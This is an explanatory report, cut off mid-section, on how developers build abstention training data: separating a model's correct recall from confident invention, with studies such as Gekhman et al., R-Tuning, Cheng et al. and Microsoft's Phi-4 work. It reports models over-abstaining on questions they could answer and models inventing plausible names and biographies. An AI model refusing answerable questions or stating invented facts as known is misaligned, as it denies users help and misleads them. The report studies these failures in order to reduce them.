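# How builders of abstention training data tell made-up answers from correct recall

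## What does it mean to say that a model should have known an answer?

A large language model is a program that writes text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. When asked for a fact it lacks, it often gives a false answer in the same confident tone it uses for true ones. Developers can train it to reply "I don't know" instead, using examples that pair each question with the reply the model should give. To write these examples, they first have to find out which questions that particular model cannot answer.

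During pretraining, developers run a model over an enormous quantity of text, and a training procedure adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts what comes next. The weights are the strengths of the connections between the small processing units in its network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the result as a "base model" with a broad stock of information. A model's parametric knowledge is whatever it can supply from its weights alone, without a web search or a document to read from. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, and it mostly shapes how the model behaves. Developers usually add examples of "I don't know" at this stage.

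Pretraining can leave a model prone to making up facts even when its training text contains no errors. A model can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's date of birth doesn't follow one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove for a simplified setting that a pretrained model's rate of false statements should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. In an earlier paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the lead author's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different date in each of three attempts, all wrong.

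A false answer of this kind, specific and stated as if the model knew it, is a hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the word differently, for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or the text in front of it, and treats truth about the world as a separate matter called factuality. In its example, a model whose training text stops in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris games have taken place. That is not a hallucination under this definition, but a builder who grades against an answer key (a list of reference answers) will mark it wrong. The stricter definition is also hard to apply to ordinary quiz questions because, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out, nobody has generally established that the answers were in the pretraining data.

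Abstention is a reply in which the model says it does not know instead of answering. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) uses the term more broadly, for any refusal to answer, including refusals of risky requests. Those refusals raise other issues, because a model may know how to make a poison and still decline to explain it. The survey also includes partial abstention, in which the model says it does not know but still guesses.

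### The label belongs to a question and a model together

When we tell a person "you should have known that," we usually mean that people in general know it or that somebody once taught it to them. For a model, the nearest equivalents would be that the fact is famous or that it was in the training text. Neither is enough to decide what to put in a training example. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) ask whether a model can answer a given question correctly, rather than what knowledge it has. They do so because most developers do not disclose their pretraining data, and because even a model that has fitted its data perfectly may be unable to use a fact flexibly when a question calls for it.

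They also draw a useful contrast with harmlessness. People decide whether a reply is harmful, and their verdict does not depend on which model wrote it. Whether a question counts as known depends on the model. Yang and colleagues put this into a small formula. Let *k* be 1 if the model knows the answer to a question and −1 if it does not. Let *c* be 1 for a correct reply, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an abstention. The reply counts as honest exactly when

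*k* × *c* = 1.

A response passes if it correctly answers a question the model knows or abstains on one it does not know. A wrong answer always gives 0 and fails. A correct answer to a question the model does not know gives −1, so a lucky guess also fails. Because *k* is specific to one model, the same "I don't know" can pass for one model and fail for another.

For this reason Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, call their training set "model-specific", meaning that another assistant would need its own. Some labels probably transfer between models better than others. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, found that, for obscure facts, models share much of what they don't know but far less of what they do know. A label can also go out of date for the model it describes, so strictly it applies only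 to one version of that model. Fine-tuning may enable a model to answer questions it used to get wrong while its training examples still prescribe "I don't know". *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) calls this "dynamic conflict".

### One trivia question, three models

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a question about which well-known band gave its first concert at a club called the Boardwalk. The correct answer is Oasis. We can imagine asking three models this question.

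Model A replies "Oasis" and gives the same reply when the question is repeated or reworded. A builder can safely put "Oasis" in A's training set as the reply to give.

On three tries, Model B outputs "The Stone Roses", "Happy Mondays" and "The Smiths". All three are Manchester bands, so B may have learned that the club was in Manchester and be guessing the band. If B has learned nothing more than the city, it should be trained to answer "I don't know".

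But B might know more than that. Suppose the builder reverses the question and asks where Oasis played their first gig, and B answers that it was the Boardwalk. Then B has stored the fact but fails to recall it when asked about the club. Researchers call this the reversal curse, and Calderon and colleagues count it among the "lost keys" of their title, as opposed to the "empty shelves" of a model that never stored the fact. The builder can't tell from the answer "The Stone Roses" whether B never stored the fact or failed to recall it.

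Model C replies that it does not know, but when told to name a band anyway, it answers "Oasis" every time. Cheng and colleagues call such cases "unknown knowns", things the assistant does not know that it knows. C's reply would have been right for model B if B did not have the answer. For C it is over-abstention, and C's training set should give "Oasis" as the answer.

C is also the easiest of the three to misjudge, because an abstention hides what the model would have answered. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) points out that an evaluator can count how many of a model's attempted answers are correct, but cannot tell how many of the questions it declined it could have got right. To find out, a builder has to get the model to answer those questions.

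### What to teach in each case

The replies of A, B and C are the three that OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) distinguishes for questions with a single right answer: accurate responses, errors and abstentions. The fact itself can be in one of three states. It is absent if the model cannot produce it in any context. It is encoded but not recalled if some helpful context, such as the passage the model learned it from, draws it out while an ordinary question does not. It is recallable if an ordinary question reliably brings it out of a model that has to give some answer. Crossing the replies with the states gives nine cases, and a cautious builder might treat them like this:

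| What the model does now | Fact absent | Fact encoded but not recalled | Fact recallable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Leave the example out | Leave the example out | Teach the answer |
| Wrong answer | Teach abstention | Leave the example out | Teach the answer |
| Abstention | Teach abstention | Leave the example out | Teach the answer |

The action depends almost entirely on the column, but asking the question once shows a builder only the row. This causes most of the difficulty in making abstention data.

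A model can give the right answer without knowing the fact, as the Boardwalk question shows. A model that knows only that the club was in Manchester might name Oasis because Oasis is the most famous band from Manchester. Teaching it "Oasis" would reward the guess. There is a case for teaching it "I don't know", but the model may have soundly inferred the answer from other facts it knows, and a builder often cannot tell inference from luck. Builders can avoid this decision by leaving the example out.

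When a model can recall a fact but its answer is marked wrong, it may have drawn an unlikely word on that occasion, or phrased a correct answer in a form the grader did not accept. Training should still teach the answer rather than abstention. Cheng and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both take the text for such examples from the model's own correct replies, so that the model is trained only on answers it has already produced.

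People could reasonably fill in the middle column differently. Someone who asks B about the Boardwalk gets a false answer whether B never stored the fact or stored it and can't recall it. The test that Yang and colleagues apply counts the question as unknown in both cases, which favours teaching abstention. But Calderon and colleagues argue that recall failures call for training that helps a model use what it has already stored, and teaching it to say "I don't know" does the opposite. Leaving the example out is a compromise. It removes one question from what is normally a large pool, whereas either of the other choices might teach the model something false about what it knows. However, the finished model then gets no guidance on borderline questions, which its users will also ask.

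### Two ways to get the label wrong

A builder can mark a question "unknown" when the model could have recalled the answer. This happens if the builder assumes C abstained because it didn't know, or tests A only on its one bad try. Such errors should cause over-abstention well beyond the mislabelled question, because fine-tuning also shifts the model's behaviour on other questions that it represents in a similar way. If enough questions that the model can readily answer are paired with "I don't know", the model learns to abstain even when it has an answer ready.

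The opposite mistake is to mark a question "known" when the model cannot recall the answer. This happens when a builder counts a lucky guess of "Oasis" as knowledge, or copies the answer key into B's training set without checking B. Training then teaches the model to produce a specific name that nothing in its weights supports. The model may memorise that name, but it also learns to guess something plausible on other questions when it cannot recall the answer, and on obscure questions most guesses are hallucinations.

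An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, trace both faults to sorting questions by whether the model's reply was correct. This method counts lucky guesses as knowledge and formatting failures as ignorance, so a model trained on the results sees contradictory examples of where its knowledge ends. They too prefer to drop the ambiguous questions.

The two mistakes need not be equally bad. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's published ranking, in which a correct answer beats no answer and no answer beats a wrong one. The ranking leaves open how much worse a wrong answer is, which depends on the use. An invented expansion of an acronym does less damage than an invented weight limit for a lift. The paper's scoring rule gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −*L* for a wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* points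 from answering, which is better than abstaining only when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). That threshold is 50 percent when *L* = 1 and 75 percent when *L* = 3. So if a model gets a fact right six times in ten, whether it "should have" answered depends partly on the penalty for a wrong answer, and two builders could label that question differently without either having misjudged the model.

### Questions that nobody could answer

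The questions discussed so far have answers that somebody could look up. Bang and colleagues give an example with no such answer. A user asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, and the model describes its unique collections of novels. Any model should abstain or reply that it has no record of the shop. The label therefore depends only on the question, and a builder can write it without testing any model.

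*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, separates "model-specific unknown knowledge", which people have and a given model lacks, from "model-agnostic unknown knowledge", which people lack as well. The answer to the Boardwalk question is model-specific unknown knowledge for B and falls in neither category for A. The answer to an unsolved scientific problem is model-agnostic. Some cases fit neither category well. For example, a private person's family knows that person's unlisted birthday, but no model can be expected to have been trained on it.

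Collections of test questions often mix these kinds. The instructions for the automated judge in *AbstentionBench* (2025), a set of tests for abstention, group unknown answers with answers outside the model's knowledge, which is sensible when the only aim is to recognise an abstention. Taking training labels from such collections is riskier. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) describes open-ended analytical questions that one benchmark marks "unknown". These questions have no settled answer, but a reasonable model should discuss them, with caveats, instead of replying "I don't know".

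Invented shops and people are easy to produce, and builders do use them as training data, but they train a different skill. A model may abstain on Storyhouse simply because the name is unfamiliar. B has trouble with the Boardwalk because the name is half familiar, and B associates enough with it to suggest three plausible bands.

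## Why can't human labellers decide it from the question alone?

A labeller, the person who writes the training examples, can safely answer "I don't know" to a question about an invented bookshop. When a question has an answer, the labeller normally writes what they know or can look up, which may be very different from what the model can recall. The example can therefore teach the model to guess if it gives an answer the model can't recall, or to abstain too often if it says "I don't know" when the model can recall the answer.

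### The argument as a conjecture

Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, made an early version of this argument about behaviour cloning, or training a model to imitate human demonstrations. A well-informed demonstrator rarely asks for information, so a model that imitates them will rarely ask either. When it lacks information, it will guess and treat the guess as an observed fact. Gao thought the worst part was that nothing alerts the developer when this happens. If the demonstrator knows less than the model, the model learns to act as if it were equally ignorant, which Gao considered wasteful but generally less dangerous.

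In an April 2023 talk at Berkeley, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman described a pretrained model as holding a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it a function that reads answers off the graph. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported one of his examples, in which a training set pairs a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo". If the model already has that fact, it learns to answer from its stored facts, but otherwise it learns to answer without having the fact. The training answer is true in both cases, so a labeller who checks it for accuracy will find nothing wrong.

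Schulman expected the same trouble when a stronger model writes the answers instead of a person. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, explained that training on facts only the stronger model has teaches the weaker one to make things up. The weaker model may also copy "I don't know" on questions it could have answered. Goldberg traced the harm to generalisation, which is what developers want from fine-tuning.

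Some readers of Goldberg's post objected that fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's weights, so the model might simply learn the new fact. Another cited OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote. It reported that models trained only on human demonstrations made things up less often than models that were then trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives scores for them. Schulman's argument suggested the opposite. A further reply said that the finding held only for the largest model. In spring 2023 Schulman's argument was plausible, but nobody in that discussion cited a direct test of it.

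The mismatch seems to be common. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) checked a set of crowd-written answers against a small model, Qwen 3 4B. The model could consistently recall 79.4 percent of the claims that depended on factual or similar knowledge, leaving about a fifth that it could not.

### Sorting facts by what one model can produce

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model not yet trained to follow instructions, using short questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. To find out what the model knew, they asked it each question after each of ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set, they collected one "greedy" answer, in which the model always picks its most probable next word, and 16 answers with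 some randomness in the choice of words, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then compared the answers with the answer key and sorted the questions into four categories.

| Category | Rule | Example, with the correct answer | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All 10 greedy answers are right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right, but not all | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
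| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but at least one random one is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

HighlyKnown corresponds to what this report calls known, and the two middle categories to weak. The researchers' check supported the Unknown label, because even after fine-tuning, models answered at most 3.2 percent of the Unknown test questions correctly. An alternative method asks the model whether the correct answer is true and marks the question unknown if the model gives that a low probability. The model later answered a much larger share of the questions marked this way correctly.

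The counts also show that the type of question helps predict whether the model can produce the right answer. It never did so for 53 percent of the training questions about where somebody was born, compared with only 5 percent of those about which country a place is in. But a labeller who wrote "I don't know" for every birthplace question would do so for thousands of people whose birthplace the model produced at least once, including 369 whose birthplace it gave reliably. Goldberg had made the same objection to rules such as never answering questions about people, calling them a very weak proxy for abstaining when the answer is unknown.

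### What learning unknown facts does to the others

Gekhman and colleagues next built training sets of 6,142 questions each and varied only the mix of categories. The design was "closed-book", meaning the model had no document to consult. No person, place or other item appeared in both the training and the test questions, so the model could not learn a test answer from the training set and had to rely on facts it had already learned. A fall in test accuracy therefore meant that the model was failing on facts it could previously produce.

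The model was slow to learn the unknown facts. When half the training facts were known and half unknown, its accuracy on separate development questions peaked after a handful of passes through the data. By then it could reproduce most of the known answers but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it could reproduce all the training answers, but its accuracy on other questions had dropped.

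The damage is clearest in training sets drawn from a single category. The table shows percentage accuracy at the best stopping point, then, after the arrow, at 50 passes.

| Training set | All test questions | HighlyKnown test questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 |
| Unknown only | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 |

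In the bottom row, a model that had learned thousands of true but unfamiliar facts lost the ability to answer over two-fifths of the questions it had been surest of. Across all their mixed training sets, the researchers found that a simple linear formula fitted the results well:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

Here *k* is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned to reproduce, and *u* is the same share for unknown examples. Accuracy fell by about 0.8 of a percentage point for every extra tenth of the training set made up of learned unknown examples. It also fell, by less than half as much, on kinds of question that were absent from training. For example, learning unfamiliar locations could make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

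Two results complicate the advice to train only on facts the model knows. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, and at that point deleting the unknown examples made almost no difference. The best training set was also MaybeKnown, the facts the model sometimes misses, rather than HighlyKnown, the facts it knows most reliably. Models trained on MaybeKnown facts got 69.9 percent of the MaybeKnown test questions right, against 60.1 percent for models trained only on HighlyKnown facts. Discarding every fact the model sometimes misses may therefore make it worse at recalling such facts.

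The researchers also tested a remedy: they replaced the answer to every Unknown question in the half-and-half training set with "I don't know". The model trained on the original set answered every test question and got 43.0 percent right at its best. The model trained on the new set answered 58.7 percent of the questions and got 61.8 percent of those right. Across all test questions, wrong answers fell from 57 percent to about 22 percent, and right answers fell from 43 percent to about 36 percent. Some of the drop in right answers must be over-abstention, and some may be lucky guesses that the model stopped making; the experiment does not separate them. After 50 passes through the training data, the new model's accuracy on the questions it answered was still 61.8 percent, whereas the original model's had slipped to 38.8 percent.

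All of this evidence comes from one model, now several generations old, and from questions with very short answers. It is also unclear why accuracy fell. Gekhman and colleagues leaned towards Schulman's explanation, that the model learns a habit of answering without grounds, because accuracy also fell on unrelated questions. They acknowledged that the model might instead have forgotten the facts.

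### Forgetting, or learning to bluff?

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, studied that question in newer open models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They used only the HighlyKnown and Unknown categories and kept some HighlyKnown questions out of training. For the smallest model, accuracy on these held-out questions rose to 93 percent while the model learned the format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. Accuracy didn't fall when the training set contained only known facts.

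The researchers invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some places had names spliced together from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly, but learning a million name-like places lowered its accuracy on held-out facts by 39 points, while learning a million random identifiers lowered it by at most 4. A habit of answering without knowledge alone doesn't explain this difference, because the model knew nothing about either kind and both should have done equal harm. Nor does a lack of room, because the harm should then have depended on the number of new facts.

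With 10,000 new facts, the loss was 2.1 points for pure identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 for two sets of partly scrambled names, and 10.3 for fully name-like places. The loss was larger the more closely the model's internal representations of the invented places had resembled those of real cities before fine-tuning.

The explanation they propose is interference. Suppose the model finds the answer for each subject by means of an internal vector, which they call its key. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, in proportion to the overlap between the two keys. Over many new facts these nudges build up, and their combined size depends on *S*, the sum of the squared overlaps. The chance of forgetting a stored fact rises as this ratio gets smaller:

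*m* / (*η*√(*S*/*d*))

Here *m* is the right answer's lead over its closest rival before fine-tuning, *η* is the learning rate (the size of each training step) and *d* is the number of dimensions in a key. Facts that the model barely recalls should be forgotten first. Kaplan and colleagues offer the formula as a guide to which facts fine-tuning damages more, not as a way to calculate how much is forgotten.

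Their main remedy is self-distillation. They first fine-tune the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the format, and keep a frozen copy. They then train on everything, penalising the model whenever its next-word probabilities drift from the copy's. The drop in accuracy on held-out facts shrank from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned the new facts almost as well. Penalising changes to the weights worked much less well. A builder who doesn't need to teach new facts can update only the attention layers, which move information between words. With this method, the model learned 1 percent of the unknown facts and kept 93 percent accuracy on held-out facts, compared with 78 percent after ordinary fine-tuning.

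The remedies also worked on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and replies in which facts appear only incidentally. Ordinary fine-tuning on 15,000 Alpaca examples left held-out factual accuracy 7.4 points below the best level reached in any run. Self-distillation reduced the gap to 1.7 points. Attention-only training reduced it to 0.9 points but produced somewhat less helpful replies.

This is good evidence that much of the harm Gekhman and colleagues measured came from interference rather than a learned habit of bluffing, but it doesn't rule out Schulman's argument. The model used to answer all the held-out questions reliably, so the experiments measure the loss of knowledge. Schulman was also worried about questions the model could never answer, and a model might keep every fact it had and still learn to guess at those. Self-distillation wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since it keeps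 the model close to a copy that has only ever seen questions followed by answers. A builder who wants the model to abstain still has to decide which questions it should abstain on.

### What people are still needed for

When questions are sorted by the model's answers, labellers don't have to judge what a particular model knows, but the method still depends on human work at several points, including supplying the answer key. If the key is wrong or out of date, a model that consistently gives the right answer will be marked as not knowing it, and training will teach it to abstain. Gekhman and colleagues avoided one common problem by dropping questions with more than one correct answer. A builder covering ordinary users' questions is less free to drop them.

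People also have to check the grader. The same study counted an answer as right only if it matched the key exactly. Of 100 rejected answers that the researchers examined, 90 were wrong, but 6 were paraphrases of the correct answer and 4 were either more or less specific than the key.

Some topics need human judgement because the training text contains contradictory claims about them. A model may then consistently repeat a common falsehood or alternate between two accounts, and sampling its answers will not show what is true. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used an automated probe of the model's knowledge but also collected a limited amount of labelled data on sensitive topics where contradictory or false statements are common.

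People can write good examples of how to abstain. Schulman wanted training data to include replies that express uncertainty, challenge a false premise or admit a mistake. In his scheme, the model learns what such replies look like from human-written examples and when to use them from reinforcement learning.

People also decide when a guess is acceptable, and they can easily do so by accident. Gekhman and colleagues counted a fact as known in the broad sense if even one answer in 170 was right. That suited their aim of identifying facts the model almost certainly lacked. A builder who used the same threshold for abstention data would teach the model to answer questions it nearly always gets wrong. Someone also has to choose the penalty for a wrong answer in a scoring rule like Kalai and colleagues'. Goldberg suggested a similar scale of rewards but warned that it is hard to get right.

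### If the labeller could see the model's answers

Most of the mismatch would disappear if a labeller had the answer key and a page of the model's sampled answers as well as the question. The labeller would see that one model gives "Oasis" every time and another names three different bands, and could write a different training example for each. This is in effect what Gekhman and colleagues did by computer. Their study needed more than 15 million answers, so a person could do it by hand only for a small sample.

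That sample might still be worth reading, because people can notice things that a count of correct answers misses. The model's answers for Scott McGrew included film director, actor, musician and journalist. Under the rule, this question counts as WeaklyKnown because "journalist" is correct. A person would probably suspect that the model was guessing common occupations and happened to get one right. The test results somewhat support this suspicion for the category as a whole, since none of the fine-tuned models got more than about 17 percent of WeaklyKnown questions right.

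Without an answer key, a labeller would find it much harder to tell correct recall from invention. For *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three families of models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked a sample of the claims against Wikipedia and selected web sources. In a random sample, 68.4 percent of the claims were true, and the evidence could not settle another 30.5 percent. The unsettled claims might be obscure facts that the model had recalled correctly or plausible inventions. Labellers who have to judge such claims unaided may rely on how convincing the claims sound. Schulman warned that human feedback tends to reward whatever is convincing, and said that "it's getting really hard for labelers to keep up with the models."

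Even with a perfect answer key, the labeller could not tell from a model's three wrong answers, all Manchester bands, whether it lacked the fact or failed to recall it. Kaplan and colleagues raise the same doubt about their own results, saying that their models may still have stored some of the facts they seemed to forget, with only the ability to retrieve them damaged.

The labeller's judgments would also describe the model as it was before training. If someone had labelled Kaplan and colleagues' held-out facts "known" before training, they would have to sample the trained model to find out which labels were no longer true.

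## How do sampled answers become training labels?

Builders have automated most of the labelling. A program puts each question to the model, a grader compares the replies with a reference answer, and a rule turns the result into a training example. The best-known methods differ in how many replies they collect, how many of those must be correct, and what text the model learns to produce. Those published before 2025 fix the labels before training starts. Newer ones use reinforcement learning and reassess each question during training, but they still grade the model's own answers to find out what it knows.

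### One prediction and an answer key

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest version. Its questions came from existing collections, including ParaRel, which asks for short facts such as a politician's nationality, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. A pretrained model answered each question once. The question went into a "certain" set if the first few words of the reply contained the reference answer, and into an "uncertain" set otherwise.

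In the main version, every training example gives the correct answer instead of abstaining. It then asks whether the model is sure that it answered accurately from its own knowledge, and ends with "I am sure" or "I am unsure" depending on the set. This uses every answer in the collection, but it also trains the model to produce answers it has just failed to give. Gekhman and colleagues later found that this can damage the model's knowledge of other facts.

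A variant replaces the answer to each uncertain question with one of 16 phrases such as "The answer is uncertain". After this training, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model answered 44 percent of the ParaRel test questions and abstained on the rest. It got 87.1 percent of those answers right. The same model with ordinary fine-tuning answered every question and got 66.5 percent right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 33.5 percent to about 6 percent, and right answers from 66.5 percent to about 38 percent.

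That loss of right answers is large, but the model got only 41.5 percent right before any fine-tuning. The labels came from the model at that stage, and the finished model answered about as many questions correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning shows that the model could have given many more right answers, though some of the extra ones may be lucky guesses.

The variant's phrases can also teach the model to make false claims. When asked where the architect Hippolyte Le Bas died, the trained model replied that it was impossible to know, although he died in Paris, as the answer key says. Zhang and colleagues had taken the phrases from a study that included unanswerable questions, and several phrases, such as "There is no known case", make a claim about the world instead of about the model. A builder can avoid teaching this kind of falsehood by writing abstentions in the first person.

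Labeling a question from a single prediction can also mistake a lucky guess for knowledge. The smallest model in the study, OpenLLaMA 3B, got 21.2 percent of the MMLU test questions right before training, which is no better than choosing among four options at random. Its "certain" set must have consisted largely of lucky guesses. After training with the replacement phrases, it answered 5.8 percent of the test questions and got 22 percent of those right, so it had learned to abstain often without learning when to abstain.

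Zhang and colleagues also tried asking each question ten times and measuring how much the answers varied. Their measure was the entropy

*u* = −Σ *p*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ,

where *p*ⱼ is the share of the ten replies that gave answer *j*. It is zero when all ten agree. They marked the half of the questions with the highest entropy "unsure", so a question's label depended partly on which other questions were in the set. Compared with the one-prediction rule, this gave the 13-billion-parameter model's confidence a better ranking of right answers above wrong ones on ParaRel and a worse one on MMLU.

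### Ten correct answers out of ten

Cheng and colleagues combined repeated sampling with an answer key. For each of 78,899 training questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, they sampled ten replies from Llama 2 7B Chat, a small Meta model, and counted a reply as correct if it contained a reference answer. They counted the model as knowing the answer only if all ten replies were correct, and then used one of those replies as the training target. The target for every other question was a fixed sentence beginning "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge".

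This rule makes it unlikely that a lucky guess will count as knowledge, but it groups facts the model recalls only some of the time with facts it never produces. For example, a question the model gets right nine times in ten is still given an abstention as its training answer. The rule labelled 55 percent of the test questions unknown.

After fine-tuning, the model's replies to the 11,313 test questions divided as follows:

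| Reply | Share of test questions |
|---|---|
| Right answer | 28.6% |
| Abstention on a question labelled unknown | 46.2% |
| Abstention on a question labelled known | 19.2% |
| Wrong answer | 6.0% |

Wrong answers were rare, but the third row shows a serious problem. The known questions made up 45 percent of the test set, so the model abstained on more than two in five of the questions it had previously answered correctly all ten times. The table also understates over-abstention, because the second row includes questions that the model usually got right. The model probably over-abstained partly because the training set paired similar questions with opposite replies whenever one scored ten and the other nine.

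Cheng and colleagues reduced the damage with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same question, making one reply more likely relative to the other. They fine-tuned the model on half of the data, then sampled new replies to the questions in the other half. They marked the model's correct reply as better than an abstention when the question was known, and an abstention as better than the model's wrong reply when it was unknown. Right answers rose from 28.6 to 39.3 percent of the test set, while abstentions on unknown questions fell from 46.2 to 38.6 percent.

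They also tested training Llama 2 on labels made for other models. It answered only 18.4 percent of the test questions correctly with labels made for Mistral 7B, and 8.9 percent with labels made for Baichuan 2 7B. Over-abstention on known questions rose to 27.7 and 36.4 percent, respectively. Both borrowed sets contained more abstentions than Llama 2's own, which probably explains part of the change, so the experiment doesn't isolate the harm from labelling the wrong facts.

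### Questions written from the pretraining text

For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta did without a ready-made set of questions. Its procedure has six steps:

1. Take a passage from the pretraining data.
2. Prompt Llama 3 to write a factual question about the passage.
3. Sample Llama 3's replies to the question.
4. Have Llama 3 grade the replies for correctness, using the passage as the reference.
5. Have Llama 3 grade the replies for informativeness.
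6. Where the replies are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write an abstention.

The passage replaces a human-written answer key, so a builder can produce questions on any subject the pretraining data covers. The procedure depends on the passage being true and on the model grading its own replies accurately.

Meta does not explain the fifth step, but there is a good reason for it. Suppose the passage says that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk. Asked which band played its first gig there, the model replies that several Manchester groups started out at the venue. One grader might accept this because it doesn't contradict the passage, while another might reject it because it doesn't name Oasis. Neither verdict shows which band the model would name if it had to choose. An abstention like Model C's doesn't show this either.

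A builder who checked only whether replies were correct would group vague ones with hallucinations. Requiring the replies to be informative as well as wrong limits the new abstentions to questions where the model gives specific, false answers. It also keeps the builder from taking a vague reply as proof that the model doesn't know the answer.

Meta said it wanted this stage of training to make the model "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge, which fits Gekhman and colleagues' findings. But its description of the procedure doesn't give the number of samples, define "consistently" or include any measurement of what the abstentions achieved. Other builders can copy the outline but have to choose the settings themselves.

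### Preference pairs and bogus questions

In the same year, Microsoft built abstention data for its small model Phi-4. Before this training, Phi-4 almost never responded that it didn't know an answer. When asked for the world's 297th-ranked tennis player, it would make up a plausible name.

Microsoft's engineers started from trivia questions such as those in TriviaQA and ran Phi-4 on each one several times to estimate how often it was right. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, then wrote a correct answer and an abstention for each question. It also wrote a "bogus" version of the question, which nobody should be able to answer, and an abstention to go with it. The fine-tuning examples followed three rules:

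- If Phi-4 was usually right, the target was the correct answer.
- If Phi-4 was usually wrong, the target was the abstention.
- For every bogus question, the target was the abstention.

The engineers also trained Phi-4 on preference pairs, using direct preference optimization (DPO). For questions Phi-4 sometimes got right, they marked the correct answer as better than abstaining, and for questions it sometimes got wrong, they marked abstaining as better than the wrong answer. They used only the first five tokens (words or pieces of words) of each reply, which concentrates the training on the point where the model starts to answer or abstain.

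A weak fact meets both conditions, so it produces both pairs. Together they rank the correct answer first, the abstention second and the wrong answer last, the same order as in OpenAI's published ranking. Cheng and colleagues' pairs use only half of this ranking for any one question, because the researchers first classify the question as known or unknown. Microsoft's version keeps more of the samples' information about weak facts, but it can't guarantee that the model will tell its right answers from its wrong ones on a new question, where there is no answer key.

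The bogus questions are real ones with small changes. In Microsoft's example, "When did Amelia Earhart cross the Atlantic Ocean?" becomes the same question about Edgar Greenwood. The two versions have nearly the same wording but different targets, at least when Phi-4 knows about Earhart. The model therefore can't learn to abstain on all questions about ocean crossings and has to consider the name. This makes these questions more useful than ones whose whole subject is odd, although they still mostly teach a model to notice unfamiliar names.

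GPT-4o classifies questions as bogus, and nobody checks whether they are. A question about Edgar Greenwood crossing the Atlantic may have a real answer, since many people have made the crossing and one of them may well have had that name. Another suggested change is to ask how many times Earhart crossed the English Channel, which a biographer might be able to answer. "I don't know" is a safe target in such cases, but a reply that the event never happened could be false.

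Microsoft tracked the effect on SimpleQA, a test of mostly obscure facts. As training went on, Phi-4 left more questions unanswered instead of guessing, but its F1 score fell from 3.7 after fine-tuning to 3.0 in the finished model. F1 combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share of its attempts that are right. Microsoft gives a hypothetical example of how this score can mislead. A model that always guesses might get 6 percent right and 94 percent wrong. If, after training, it gets 3 percent right, gets 3 percent wrong and abstains on 94 percent, its F1 score drops from 6 to about 5.6, although nearly all its false answers are gone. The finished Phi-4 still sometimes invented a biography for a plausible name, a mistake very similar to the one the bogus questions target.

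### Labels that change during training

In reinforcement learning the model produces fresh answers throughout training, and a builder can use them to keep the labels up to date.

The methods discussed here use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes a group of replies to one question, and each reply *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ. The algorithm then computes the reply's "advantage":

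*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative one less likely. If every reply earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

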